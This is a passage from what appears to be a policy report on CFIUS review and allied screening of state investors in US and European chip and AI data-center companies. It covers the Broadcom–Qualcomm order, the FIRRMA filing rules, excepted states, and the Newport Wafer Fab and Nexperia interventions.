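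On January 29, Qualcomm sought protection from the takeover by filing a notice without the bidder, asking CFIUS to review the contest for board seats. On March 4, two days before the scheduled shareholder vote, the Treasury widened the case to the whole takeover, and CFIUS ordered Qualcomm to delay the vote. BNN Bloomberg (2018) noted that such scrutiny was unusual for a deal the companies had not agreed to.

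Qualcomm then published the letter in which a Treasury official explained the concerns, so outsiders know far more about this case than about most. According to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Letter from Treasury Department to Broadcom and Qualcomm regarding CFIUS* (2018), CFIUS expected Broadcom to run Qualcomm as a private equity firm would, cutting long-term research to improve short-term profit. Broadcom had arranged $106 billion in debt for the purchase, which would add to the pressure to cut research. Its chief executive had also talked of resetting Qualcomm's patent licensing business, which paid for the research. The letter cited press reports that Broadcom had spent six times as much on acquisitions as on research over a dozen years.

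The harm would come later, through 5G, the next generation of mobile networks. Companies negotiate common technical standards for these networks, and those with the best research have the most influence. CFIUS reasoned that if Qualcomm did less research, Chinese companies would fill the gap, and the United States could end up relying on networks built around technology from suppliers it did not trust. Huawei already owned about a tenth of the essential 5G patents.

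CFIUS also worried that a new owner might disrupt the classified Pentagon contracts on which Qualcomm was the only supplier. It mentioned risks from Broadcom's "relationships with third party foreign entities", but did not identify those entities and said that much of its analysis was classified.

On March 12 Trump prohibited the takeover. The White House's *Presidential Order Regarding the Proposed Takeover of Qualcomm Incorporated by Broadcom Limited* also disqualified all 15 people Broadcom had listed as possible directors. Broadcom withdrew its bid, and the next month it completed its move to the United States.

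Lawyers at Freshfields objected in *President Trump blocks Broadcom takeover of Qualcomm despite re-domiciliation efforts* (2018) that the research argument had little to do with foreign ownership. They wrote that an American private equity firm might equally have loaded Qualcomm with debt or changed its licensing practices, and CFIUS could not have stopped it. They are right about the published reasoning. The classified material might show a stronger link to foreign ownership, but outsiders cannot check. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin tried to limit the decision's reach by stating that it concerned "this particular transaction only" (U.S. Treasury Department, *Statement by Secretary Mnuchin on the President's Decision Regarding Broadcom's Takeover Attempt*, 2018).

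The case nevertheless widened the grounds on which CFIUS could object to an investor from a friendly country. CFIUS could treat ordinary business decisions as a risk if they would weaken an American company against a Chinese rival, without having to believe that Broadcom meant harm or that Singapore's government would interfere.

### The recurring tests and a friendly state's fund

CFIUS has no published checklist for chip deals. In these cases it repeatedly focused on the source of the money, the military value of the technology, the security of supply to the US government, and whether the buyer was carrying out a state's industrial plan.

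CFIUS dismissed the South Korean state banks' loans in the 1990s as too small to matter. In the Aixtron case, however, the Treasury specifically named a state lender, and in the Lattice case the White House traced the money through six entities. A Gulf sovereign fund buying in its own name would not require such tracing, because its government owner is already known. Tracing matters more when the fund invests through a private manager or alongside others. If a Gulf fund and a Chinese state company both invested in one partnership, a reviewer would find both.

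**Military use** is a concern about the target's technology, so it applies even to friendly buyers. In February 2017 Infineon, a private chip maker from Germany, a NATO ally, gave up its $850 million purchase of Wolfspeed, an American maker of power and radio chips, because CFIUS had found a security risk that it saw no way to mitigate. Wolfspeed worked with gallium nitride, which also came up in the Lumileds and Aixtron cases. For a Gulf fund, the natural worry would be that the technology would reach a third country. CFIUS does consider a buyer's other relationships, as it did with Broadcom's unnamed foreign partners.

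On supply to the government, a patient state owner may look better than a commercial one. CFIUS feared that Broadcom's debts would force it to cut research at Qualcomm, whereas a sovereign fund can wait for its returns and need not borrow heavily. Abu Dhabi kept the former IBM plants running, and the Pentagon kept buying from them. But only five months after the Broadcom order, GlobalFoundries retreated from the most advanced chips because of the cost, which was close to what CFIUS had feared. The US government had no obvious way to object, since it had cleared the owner years earlier.

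Sebastian Heilmann, who then led the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, told The New York Times that Chinese state industrial programs aimed to replace foreign technology leaders in China and in export markets. A buyer with that aim might move a company's technology abroad even at a loss, so its commercial interests offer less assurance that the technology will stay. Gulf governments also have industrial plans and want AI companies, data centers and skilled jobs at home, but their plans depend, at least for now, on buying American technology, which makes them less threatening than China's. This difference would shrink if a Gulf fund bought a chip designer to set up a rival at home.

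The weight of each concern is hard to judge because several usually appeared together, but the cleared deals help a little. In 2016 CFIUS let ChemChina, a central state company, buy the Swiss seed and pesticide maker Syngenta, which had a large American business. State ownership and a national priority, in that case food, were therefore not enough to stop a deal. Infineon's bid had no state plan behind it and still failed, which suggests that military value could matter more than the identity of the buyer.

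In January 2018 CFIUS cleared the sale of Akrion, a Pennsylvania company that makes machines for cleaning silicon wafers, to Naura, a state-backed Beijing company. Hughes Hubbard's *Broadcom-Qualcomm Blocked Deal Shows Expanding CFIUS Reach in High-Tech Sector* suggests that the sale may have passed because Akrion made equipment rather than chips. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Aixtron and Xcerra also made equipment and their sales failed, Xcerra's only a month later. Akrion was much smaller, selling for about $15 million, and its machines may have been easier to replace.

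Magnachip fits none of this well. It mostly made chips for phone and television screens and for managing power, and there was no public evidence that the US government relied on it. Unless the public record omits something important, by 2021 it was nearly enough for a refusal that the buyer was Chinese and the target made chips. That shift would have helped funds from friendly states, since sellers who could no longer count on Chinese money had one more reason to look to the Gulf.

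## The US rules for state investors since 2018

The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) became law on August 13, 2018, and expanded the law President Trump had used five months earlier to stop Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm. Until then, CFIUS could review only deals that might give a foreign buyer control of a US business. FIRRMA added four kinds of deal: minority stakes that carry certain rights in sensitive companies, changes in an existing foreign shareholder's rights, arrangements designed to evade review, and purchases or leases of certain land. It also made some filings mandatory for the first time.

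The Treasury wrote the details into Part 800 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It ran a pilot program for critical technology companies from November 2018, and the full rules took effect on February 13, 2020. Companies had asked the Treasury to raise the threshold for control and to exempt small deals, but it refused both requests in its *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020). A purchase as small as Huawei's $2 million deal for 3Leaf's assets can therefore still be reviewed.

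### Control and covered investments

Control is the power to decide a company's important matters, and the rules set no fixed percentage for it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Control* section lists such matters as selling the main assets, approving the budget, moving research facilities and ending significant contracts. A private equity fund with 7 percent of the votes has control if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts. An investor with 9 percent has control if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. But an investor with 13 percent and one of seven directors does not have control if its other rights are ordinary protections for a minority shareholder, such as the right to buy enough new shares to keep its percentage.

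Several foreign investors can have control together if they act in concert, even informally. CFIUS also considers whether they belong to the same state, so it could assess two Abu Dhabi funds in one funding round together.

The rules also cover some minority stakes that don't give the investor control. A minority stake in a TID US business is a "covered investment" if it brings access to the company's technical information, a board or observer seat, or a say in decisions about critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data. As FindLaw's *Covered investment* sets out, any one of these rights is enough. The right to nominate a director counts as a seat, but voting shares does not by itself count as a say in these decisions.

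An investment can be covered however small the stake. In one example in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions that are covered control transactions*, a 4 percent stake in a critical technology company is a covered investment if it comes with a board observer seat. A 4 percent stake with a right to be consulted on licensing the technology is also covered, even if the investor never uses that right.

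AI laboratories raise money repeatedly, so the same investor may buy shares in several rounds. If CFIUS clears a 4 percent stake with technical access and the investor later buys another 5 percent with a board seat, the second purchase is a new covered investment. It would not be one if the investor gained no new rights. An investor that CFIUS has already cleared to take direct control can normally buy the remaining shares without another review.

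Passive stakes can avoid review in two ways. The old exemption for purely passive holdings of 10 percent or less still applies, though an investor that negotiates for a director loses it. A larger holding can also stay outside the rules if it gives the investor neither control nor any of the three rights. A state investor can therefore supply a great deal of money without triggering a review if it gives up influence. The Emirati AI company G42 took this route with non-voting shares in the chip designer Cerebras.

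### When a state investor must file

A state investor has to file if it is acquiring at least 25 percent of the votes in a TID US business and one foreign state holds at least 49 percent of the votes in the investor. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial interest* section counts both direct and indirect holdings, but calculates them in an unusual way.

A company that holds at least half of another's votes is its parent, and the rule counts a parent's interest as 100 percent. Suppose a Gulf state owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 50 percent of the buyer. The rule treats the holding company as owning all of the buyer, so the state's interest in the buyer counts as 60 percent. That is above the 49 percent threshold, whereas multiplying the two stakes would give only 30 percent. If the buyer takes 25 percent or more of the target, the parties have to file.

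The rule raises only the parent's share of its subsidiary to 100 percent, leaving the state's share of the parent unchanged. In the regulation's example, a government that owns 75 percent of a parent is therefore treated as owning 75 percent of the subsidiary. If the holding company in the Gulf example owned 49 percent of the buyer, it would no longer be a parent. The state's 60 percent would then be multiplied by 49 percent, and its share of the buyer would drop to 29.4 percent.

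For a fund, the rule counts only the state's interest in the general partner, the partner that makes the decisions. If the same state supplies 80 percent of a fund's money but has no interest in the independent American firm that manages it as general partner, the state's share under the rule is zero. The U.S. Treasury Department wanted the test to focus on whoever normally makes a fund's day-to-day decisions.

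The table assumes that the buyer takes at least 25 percent of a TID US business.

| How the state holds its interest | Share by money or multiplication | Share under the rule | State-investor filing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent of a company that owns 50 percent of the buyer | 30 percent | 60 percent | Yes |
| 60 percent of a company that owns 49 percent of the buyer | 29.4 percent | 29.4 percent | No |
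| 80 percent of a fund's money, none of its independent US manager | 80 percent | 0 percent | No |
| 5 percent of a fund's money, 60 percent of its manager | 5 percent | 60 percent | Yes |

The rules add together the stakes held by one state's national and subnational governments. If an Abu Dhabi fund held 30 percent of a buyer directly and a Dubai fund held 20 percent, the United Arab Emirates would have 50 percent, enough to meet the 49 percent test. An Emirati fund and a Saudi fund with the same stakes would not meet it, because neither state would reach 49 percent alone.

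A wholly state-owned fund that buys in its own name always meets the second threshold, so only the 25 percent threshold matters. Few investors get that many votes in a leading AI laboratory, where state investors usually join large groups of shareholders. This filing rule is therefore much more likely to affect the purchase of a smaller chip or infrastructure company than a stake in one of these laboratories.

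The *Mandatory declarations* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the parties to file at least 30 days before completing the deal. They may file a full notice instead of a short declaration. If CFIUS answers a declaration by saying it cannot reach a decision, the parties may still close the deal, but without a safe harbor.

Investors sometimes take their shares at once and agree to wait for their board seat until CFIUS has cleared it. This does not delay the filing deadline, because the completion date is the day any ownership interest first changes hands, even if the rights come later, according to 2023 Treasury guidance reported by Covington. CFIUS does not give advisory opinions on whether a filing is mandatory, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal*, so companies must judge for themselves and can face a civil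 penalty if they are wrong. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) notes that the Treasury revised its penalty rules in November 2024.

### The export licence test

A separate filing rule applies to private as well as state investors and has no 25 percent minimum for the stake in the target. It covers a US company that produces, designs, tests, manufactures, fabricates or develops a critical technology for which it would need US permission to export to the investor. The investor must be gaining control or making a covered investment. The Treasury's pilot program had instead tied this duty to 27 industries, semiconductors among them, and the licence test replaced the industry list in late 2020. (Some of the worked examples in the regulation still apply the old test.)

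Under this test, whether the parties must file depends on the investor's country. Suppose an American company designs a chip that needs an export licence for the Emirates, and an Abu Dhabi fund takes a 4 percent stake with a board observer seat. The parties must file, even though the stake is far below 25 percent. They would not have to file under this test if the chip needed no licence for export to the investor's country.

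Routing the investment through a subsidiary in such a country does not help, because the test also covers anyone who holds a large enough voting interest in the direct investor. In the regulation's example, a 25 percent shareholder from a licence-requiring country is enough, so a fund that wholly owns its European subsidiary would meet this condition.

Most licence exceptions do not remove the duty to file. If a chip could go to the Emirates under an ordinary exception, the parties would still have to treat it as needing a licence, and only a few specified exceptions change this. Granting individual licences does not remove the duty either, because it depends on whether a licence would be required. The US government could therefore approve large chip exports to the Gulf without ending the duty, which would disappear only if the government dropped the licence requirement itself or allowed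 the exports under one of the specified exceptions.

The export test also exempts investors who hold their stake through a company that already operates under a proxy agreement or similar arrangement and has a valid clearance for classified work. The state-investor rule has no matching exemption, so a state that takes 25 percent of a TID US business through such a company would still have to file.

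### Funds and loans

Most foreign limited partners in an American fund do not have to file anything. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific clarification for investment funds* section, a foreign limited partner can sit on the fund's advisory committee without making a covered investment if the general partner runs the fund exclusively and is not a foreign person. The limited partner must also have no control over the fund's investment decisions, no unilateral power to dismiss the general partner, and no access to the target's technical information.

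One commenter on the draft rule suggested that the Treasury intended it as a barrier to state-owned funds, because they could not claim an exemption from mandatory filing available to some other funds. The Treasury replied that the exemption was meant for passive partners in funds that someone else manages, not for funds that a government owns or controls. A sovereign fund can still use the exemption by becoming a limited partner in another firm's fund.

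The partner's rights determine how the rules treat it, however much money it puts in. In one of the control examples, two limited partners each hold 49 percent of a fund and the general partner holds 2 percent. If the general partner makes all the important decisions, it alone has control. If each limited partner can veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on company boards, all three have control. A foreign limited partner that doesn't control the fund can still have a covered investment of its own, and a duty to file, if it gains access to a company's technical information.

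Canyon Bridge, the fund that tried to buy Lattice, would be a hard case under these rules. Chinese state entities supplied 99 percent of its money, but that share alone would not have required a filing if its general partner had been truly independent and American. CFIUS could still have reviewed the deal without a filing, but it would first have had to show that the manager was not actually independent. The mandatory filing rules depend on the parties' own account of who runs the fund, which was the main point in dispute in the Lattice case.

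Loans have a wider exemption. A foreign loan to a US business is not a covered transaction by itself, even if the lender takes security over the company's shares or assets, or the borrower promises not to sell its main assets. But a loan that gives the lender a share of the profits or the right to appoint directors is closer to equity. For example, a foreign bank's loan to a TID US business is a covered investment if the bank receives dividends and one of fifteen board seats in return.

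If a borrower defaults, or is about to, CFIUS will accept a filing once there is a significant possibility that the foreign lender will take control of it. Lenders asked for relief from the 30-day deadline, and the Treasury answered that lenders usually spend more than 30 days trying to rescue a loan. The Treasury also exempted some bank syndicates in which the foreign lender cannot act without the American lenders' consent.

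For AI compute loans, CFIUS's power to review a state lender depends largely on the collateral. A lender that would take over a data center company's main assets on default could gain a US business, which CFIUS could review. A lender that would receive only chips probably would not gain a US business, because machinery and inventory alone do not make a business under the regulation. Export controls would then be the government's main means of stopping the lender from shipping the chips abroad.

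Convertible notes are loans that can turn into shares, so CFIUS considers how soon conversion might happen, whether the investor controls the timing, and whether the size of the resulting stake can already be calculated. If a foreign investor can choose to convert after six months and would then own half of the company, CFIUS may take the rights attached to those shares into account from the start. Much of Abu Dhabi's first payment into GlobalFoundries was in convertible notes, which CFIUS would assess in this way today.

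### The four excepted states

As of July 2026, CFIUS listed only Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as excepted foreign states. The list did not include Singapore, Japan, or any Gulf state or member of the European Union.

A minority stake taken by a qualifying investor from one of the four excepted countries is not a covered investment, and government ownership of that investor does not trigger the state-investor filing. The investor can also buy control of a critical technology company without making the filing tied to export licences, though CFIUS can still review any purchase of control. A Canadian pension fund would normally be outside the rules if it took 10 percent of an AI chip designer and a board seat, but not if it bought the whole company.

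A Gulf fund cannot obtain this status by setting up an office in London. The Treasury's conditions include limits on owners and board members from other countries, and they also apply to the investor's parent companies. The British entry also excludes the Crown Dependencies and overseas territories, such as Jersey and the Cayman Islands, where many investment funds are registered.

The U.S. Treasury Department's *How did Treasury determine the eligible foreign states under the regulations?* explains that CFIUS chose the first three countries for their intelligence sharing with the United States and their defense industries' close ties to the U.S. defense industry. CFIUS added New Zealand in January 2022 for similar reasons. To stay on the list, a state must also screen foreign investment effectively. CFIUS considers whether the state can block and unwind deals, looks for unreported ones,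 and can share security information with Washington. Good relations and large investments would therefore not be enough to put a Gulf state on the list.

During the drafting, companies proposed a "trusted investor" category for buyers from other countries, based on their record with CFIUS. The Treasury rejected this because excepted status removes part of the Committee's legal power to review a deal, and it thought a company's record was better suited to deciding who must file. It also warned against reading the list as a judgment on individual investors, so a fund's failure to qualify does not mean that CFIUS considers it dangerous.

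### Which AI companies count as sensitive

CFIUS can review the purchase of any American data center company, whether or not it counts as critical infrastructure. The classification matters for minority stakes and mandatory filings, and the list of critical infrastructure in the 2020 rules covers data centers only narrowly.

Appendix A of the rules, which the law firm Vorys reproduces in *Appendix A to CFIUS Regulations*, has 28 entries. The only one that names data centers covers those at the same site as a submarine cable landing point, landing station or termination station. Its size, its customers or the value of its models would not by themselves put a large AI campus in Ohio or Texas on the list. The list reflects an older concern that someone might tap or cut telecom traffic as it entered the country.

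An inland data center company can still qualify through something else it owns. The appendix covers internet exchange points that support public peering (the direct exchange of traffic between networks) and fiber cables that directly serve listed military bases. It also covers power plants that are part of the bulk-power system (the high-voltage grid and the generation that keeps it reliable) and batteries connected to that system. An AI campus could therefore qualify because it has a large battery linked to the high-voltage grid. A gas plant that supplied only the campus and had no grid connection probably would not qualify.

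Under these rules, CFIUS could review the hypothetical Gulf fund's purchase of 60 percent of an Ohio company with three data centers, because the fund would gain control. But unless the company has one of these other assets, develops critical technology or holds enough sensitive personal data, the fund would not have to file, even though one site trains frontier models. If the fund instead bought 20 percent with a board seat and no control, CFIUS would ordinarily have no jurisdiction.

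The critical technology category does not fill the gap, because it depends on what a company makes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical technologies* section refers to the US Munitions List, which covers weapons and defense items, and to the Commerce Department's export control list. A company that designs export-controlled AI chips clearly qualifies. One that buys thousands of those chips and rents them out is a user, so the chips alone do not qualify it. The Treasury has made clear that checking whether a component fits does not count as testing it.

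AI laboratories are harder to classify. A laboratory that designs its own controlled chips is a critical technology company, whatever its main business. Its models count only if the control list covers them. The Commerce Department put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control in January 2025, then announced in May that it would rescind the rule. The list that applies to a deal is generally the one in force when the parties sign a binding agreement. A technology that comes under control between signing and closing does not create a duty to file.

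A laboratory can also qualify through the data it holds. The usual threshold is identifiable data on more than one million people at some point in the past year, in categories listed in the regulation, such as financial data that could reveal hardship. A popular chatbot could easily reach that number, though the information its users type in may not fall into a listed category. This is a strange basis for reviewing a frontier laboratory, because the main security risk may be the theft of its models.

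### Building instead of buying

New data center campuses, like other greenfield investments, usually fall outside CFIUS review. In the regulation's example, a foreign company sets up an American subsidiary, finances and builds a plant, buys supplies and technology, and hires the staff. This is not a covered control transaction because the company acquires no existing business. The same would be true of a Gulf fund that bought empty land in Texas and built a data center there. CFIUS could review the land purchase only if its separate real estate rules covered the site.

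Small changes can bring a project back within the rules. An empty warehouse is not a US business, but a warehouse sold with its staff, customer list, equipment and management software is. Similarly, a joint venture is outside the rules if a foreign investor supplies money and managers while an American partner supplies land and equipment that do not amount to a business. But the venture is covered if the American partner also contributes intellectual property and other intangible assets, and its contributions together make up a business.

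Whether a deal can be reviewed also depends on when the state fund invests. A start-up that has incorporated, hired people, written business plans and rented an office without the foreign investor's involvement is already a US business. A state fund that joins a developer at the beginning of a new campus may therefore avoid review, while one that takes control of the same developer a year later cannot, even though the risk at the finished site could be the same.

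Contracts for output or technology are also usually outside the rules. In one example, a foreign company agrees to buy an American manufacturer's entire annual production of armored vehicles under a long-term contract. Neither that contract nor a licence to make the vehicles using the manufacturer's technology is a covered control transaction. By the same reasoning, a foreign state could ordinarily rent all of a data center's computing capacity without coming under CFIUS jurisdiction, unless the contract also gave it control over important company decisions. Another example treats buying software alone the same way, which suggests that buying a copy of a model would also be outside the rules, though export controls might still apply.

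People who want to close the greenfield gap can point out that the owner of a new data center has more freedom than the buyer of an old one, because the owner chooses the builders, power controllers and network equipment before any American operator has worked there. The Global Crossing agreement required approval of new equipment to guard against back doors, and in a new building all the equipment is new. The largest AI training sites are often new, so the exemption covers many of the facilities with the most valuable models.

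Export licences cover only part of the gap. Washington can impose conditions on a Gulf owner's campus in Abu Dhabi because the American chips it needs must be exported. Chips delivered to Texas normally stay in the country, so the same owner could face fewer conditions there. The site's American tenant may insist on good security, but it needs computing quickly and has little reason to consider every risk to the government.

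One argument against extending review to greenfield projects is that a new data center adds American computing capacity, and the investor's arrival doesn't immediately deprive anyone of an existing supplier or expose a company's secrets. GlobalFoundries' planned New York plant was attractive partly for this reason. If reviews made building in the United States much slower, investors could instead fund campuses in their own countries, where American courts and inspectors have less power. Reviewing every foreign-built factory, warehouse and office would also give CFIUS far more work, and it already reviews only a small fraction of the deals within its jurisdiction.

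These objections are strong against a general extension but much weaker against a narrow one. Congress could limit review to large AI data centers that a foreign state would own or operate, which would cover few projects and exempt ordinary factories. The review could also be lighter when an American company runs the machines and the foreign state owns only the building. In 2025 the Trump administration pledged to seek stronger powers over greenfield projects, but expanding them would probably require new legislation, because FIRRMA defines what CFIUS may review.

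Adding inland AI data centers to Appendix A should be easier, because the Treasury wrote the appendix and said in 2020 that it would revise the list when security needs changed. Listing data centers above a certain size would let CFIUS review a state's minority stake with a board seat and would require a filing when a state investor took 25 percent or more. It would not cover a state that builds its own site from the beginning.

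## Allied screening of state investors, 2016 to 2026

In 2016, most US allies had weaker screening laws than the United States, and many had none. That summer, Germany allowed the Chinese appliance maker Midea to take over Kuka, a leading German maker of industrial robots. In December, President Obama's order ended the Chinese bid for Aixtron while Germany was still reconsidering its clearance. In February 2017, Germany, France and Italy asked the European Commission for common rules on takeovers that foreign states direct or finance.

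Another gap in German law appeared in 2018, when State Grid, China's state-owned electricity company, wanted to buy 20 percent of 50Hertz, which runs the high-voltage grid in eastern Germany. The government could review only purchases of 25 percent or more, so it had its development bank, KfW, buy the stake instead. By the end of the year, the government had lowered the review threshold to 10 percent for critical infrastructure.

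### The European Union's framework

The EU adopted its first regulation on investment screening in 2019. A government examining a foreign purchase had to tell the other member states and the Commission, which could comment, but the target's home country still decided alone. Governments could consider whether a foreign state controlled the buyer, including through significant funding. That wording fit bidders like Aixtron's, whose private owners relied on state loans.

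The EU's FDI Screening Regulation did not require member states to screen foreign investment. Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation* counts 14 member states that had no screening mechanism when the regulation entered into force in April 2019. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the regulation did not generally cover purchases by companies established in a member state, even if non-EU investors owned those companies.

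The EU's replacement regulation on foreign investment screening is now law but does not yet apply. The Council of the EU adopted it on June 8, 2026, and it entered into force on July 16, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026). Member states have until January 17, 2028 to bring their own rules into line, according to Paul, Weiss' *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026).

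From then on, all 27 countries will have to screen a common minimum list of sectors. Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026) reported that the list includes AI and digital infrastructure, and that the duty extends to foreign investments made through EU subsidiaries. So a Gulf fund could not avoid review by buying a data center company through a Luxembourg subsidiary. Every country must also be able to call in deals that nobody notified. Arthur Cox's *FDI Screening in Ireland* (2026) says countries can do this for at least 15 months after completion, and for up to five years in some countries.

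The Commission still has no veto. National governments keep the decision, may adopt stricter rules than the minimum, and will send only high-risk cases through the EU's cooperation procedure. A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* (2026) predicts that substantial differences between countries will remain. A state investor refused by one country may still find another that wants the same project.

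### Britain's power to reopen a deal

After Canyon Bridge bought the chip designer Imagination in 2017, Britain learned how little it could do once a sale had closed. In April 2020 Canyon Bridge's Chinese state investor, China Reform, tried to put its own people on Imagination's board. It dropped the plan after British politicians objected, but ministers had few legal means of stopping it because the merger law then in force normally gave them only four months after a deal to intervene.

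The UK's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, gave ministers much more power to screen deals. A buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25 percent of a company active in any of 17 sensitive sectors, and a deal that closes without the required approval is void. The sectors include AI, computing hardware, communications and data infrastructure, though the 2021 definition of data infrastructure mainly covered companies that serve public authorities.

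The government can also call in deals in any sector that did not require notification, if the buyer gains at least "material influence" over the company's policy, which can happen with a stake well below 25 percent. It must do so within six months of learning of the deal, and normally within five years of closing. If it finds a security risk, it can make a final order blocking the deal, unwinding it or attaching conditions.

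The Act contains no special test for state investors and applies even to British buyers. In 2021 the government said it did not regard sovereign wealth funds or other state-owned investors as inherently more dangerous. Morgan Lewis nonetheless expects a foreign state's investment in British data infrastructure to attract scrutiny whatever its size. The two positions are compatible because state ownership may affect the assessment of a particular deal even without a special test.

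### Newport Wafer Fab and Elmos

The first completed company takeover that Britain unwound under the Act was the purchase of Newport Wafer Fab in South Wales, the country's largest chip plant, as Schmidt, Lee and Pizzetti (2022) point out in *Takeaways For Transaction Parties After UK Acquisition Block*. Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, already held 14 percent. It bought the other 86 percent on July 5, 2021, according to the UK government's *Publication of notice of Final Order* (2022). By Nexperia's account in Asia Financial, two earlier security reviews had found no reason to block the purchase.

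In April 2022 members of the US Congress asked President Biden to press London to act. The British government called in the deal the next month, about six weeks before its deadline to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Reflections on the UK Government’s Decision to Unwind Nexperia’s Acquisition*. On November 16 it ordered Nexperia to sell the 86 percent stake.

The Stack quotes the two grounds. The first was that the plant might start making compound semiconductors again, and the know-how could then leave Britain. These chips are made from materials such as gallium nitride instead of silicon. The second was that the site's location among other Welsh technology firms might give Nexperia access to their expertise, and that its presence might shut those firms out of future projects that mattered for national security.

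Neither ground alleged wrongdoing by Nexperia, and the first depended on work the plant was not doing at the time. A reviewer who applied the same reasoning to a data center could object to models that a tenant might train there years later. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much American pressure mattered, because the published order gave little detail and the minister had intelligence they did not.

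Nexperia sold the plant to the American company Vishay in 2024 for $177 million. The UK government attached conditions even to that purchase, which it announced in *Acquisition of Neptune 6 Ltd by Siliconix Inc* (2024), named for the plant's holding company and Vishay's subsidiary. Britain followed the same pattern with FTDI, a Scottish chip designer. In November 2024 it ordered the Chinese-owned holder of 80.2 percent of the company to sell its stake, and the UK government's *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2026) records a further final order on the new buyer, in force since July 1, 2026.

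A week before the Newport order, the German cabinet had stopped Elmos, which supplies the car industry, from selling a chip factory in Dortmund to the Swedish company Silex. Silicon UK's *UK Government Blocks Newport Wafer Fab Acquisition, Citing National Security* notes that Silex's parent was the Chinese group Sai Microelectronics. China's Big Fund was among Sai's shareholders. The economics ministry found that the sale would endanger Germany's public order and security and that conditions could not remove the danger.

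Germany's veto of the Elmos factory sale surprised the companies, which had received a draft clearance after about ten months of review. The price was only €85 million and the production technology was old, so military use is a less obvious explanation than in the Aixtron case. By then Germany was worried about losing any chip factory, after a shortage had halted its car plants. The American company Littelfuse later agreed to pay about €93 million for the factory, so the veto did not prevent Elmos from getting a reasonable price.

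### The Dutch intervention in Nexperia

Chinese investors bought Nexperia before the Netherlands had a general screening law. The Dutch chip maker NXP sold it in 2017 to JAC Capital, a state-backed Chinese investment firm, and Wise Road, a Chinese investment firm that later failed to buy Magnachip. Wingtech has owned Nexperia since 2019. The Dutch screening law took effect in 2023 and covers only deals from September 2020 onward, so the government could not use it to reopen the purchase.

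In December 2024 the US government put Wingtech on its Entity List, a register of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. On September 29, 2025 it extended such restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, which would have included Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act against Nexperia. This emergency law lets ministers secure essential supplies, and no government had invoked it since 1952, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

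Karremans said his reason was the conduct of Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025), he described improper transfers of equipment, money, technology and patents to a foreign company that Zhang controlled outside the Nexperia group, and plans to close or shrink the European plants and laboratories once enough had moved. Nexperia makes simple chips that European carmakers use in large numbers, and Karremans believed that its European wafer production would soon have disappeared.

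The order left Nexperia's ownership unchanged but barred the company for up to a year from changing its assets, intellectual property, business operations or staff, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*, and let the minister stop decisions that could harm production or know-how. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs had been holding voluntary talks with the company about security since late 2023. Karremans insisted that he had acted without instructions from any other country. Because of the timing, many people suspect that American pressure played a part, although his account of Zhang's conduct would justify concern without it.

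China responded within days by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, where the company cuts, packages and tests many of the chips it begins making in Europe. Some customers had to stop production. After the United States and China agreed on November 1 to restart the shipments, Karremans suspended his order on November 19, keeping only a duty to report movements of equipment and knowledge between sites. He had not revoked the order by June 2026, according to Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026). It was due to expire after one year, in September 2026, unless the government renewed it.

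Control of Nexperia now depends on a separate court case. On October 1, 2025, some of the company's directors petitioned the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes within companies. It suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and placed all but one of the shares with an administrator. In February 2026 it ordered a full investigation and kept these measures in place. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* states that Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares and has temporarily lost only its voting majority. The judges did not rule on whether the minister had been right to intervene.

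Nexperia has since split in practice. Wingtech controls the Chinese subsidiaries, while the court's appointees run the rest and are adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Nexperia is suing Wingtech, the Chinese unit and Zhang for damages it estimates at $2 billion (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)). Wingtech has sued in China, where a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan, and has given notice of a claim against the Dutch state under an investment treaty.

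On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech, Zhang and others not to interfere with Nexperia's business or with its court-appointed officials (Reuters, *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight*, 2026). Wingtech says the fines can total €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), which also reports that the officials may now ask investors about a majority or minority stake. The officials deny planning to expropriate Wingtech. Wingtech intends to appeal and argues that the ruling has no effect in China.

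The Dutch government acted too late to keep the company intact. It had a factual complaint about the owner's conduct, which the British government lacked at Newport, and a court independently found reasons for doubt. But the owner's home state controlled an indispensable stage of production. A Gulf owner of a European data center would not have that leverage unless the site depended on hardware, software or staff in the Gulf.

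### Two Gulf stakes in European telecom companies

The closest European parallels to Gulf money in AI infrastructure involve telecom networks. In 2022 the Emirati telecom company e&, formerly Etisalat, bought 9.8 percent of the British mobile carrier Vodafone. The Emirati state owns 60 percent of e& through a sovereign fund, the Emirates Investment Authority. By May 2023 e& had raised its stake in Vodafone to 14.6 percent, and the two companies signed a relationship agreement. According to Travers Smith, the agreement gave the chief executive of e& a seat on Vodafone's board as long as e& kept that holding. If the stake rose above 20 percent, e& could nominate a second, independent director.

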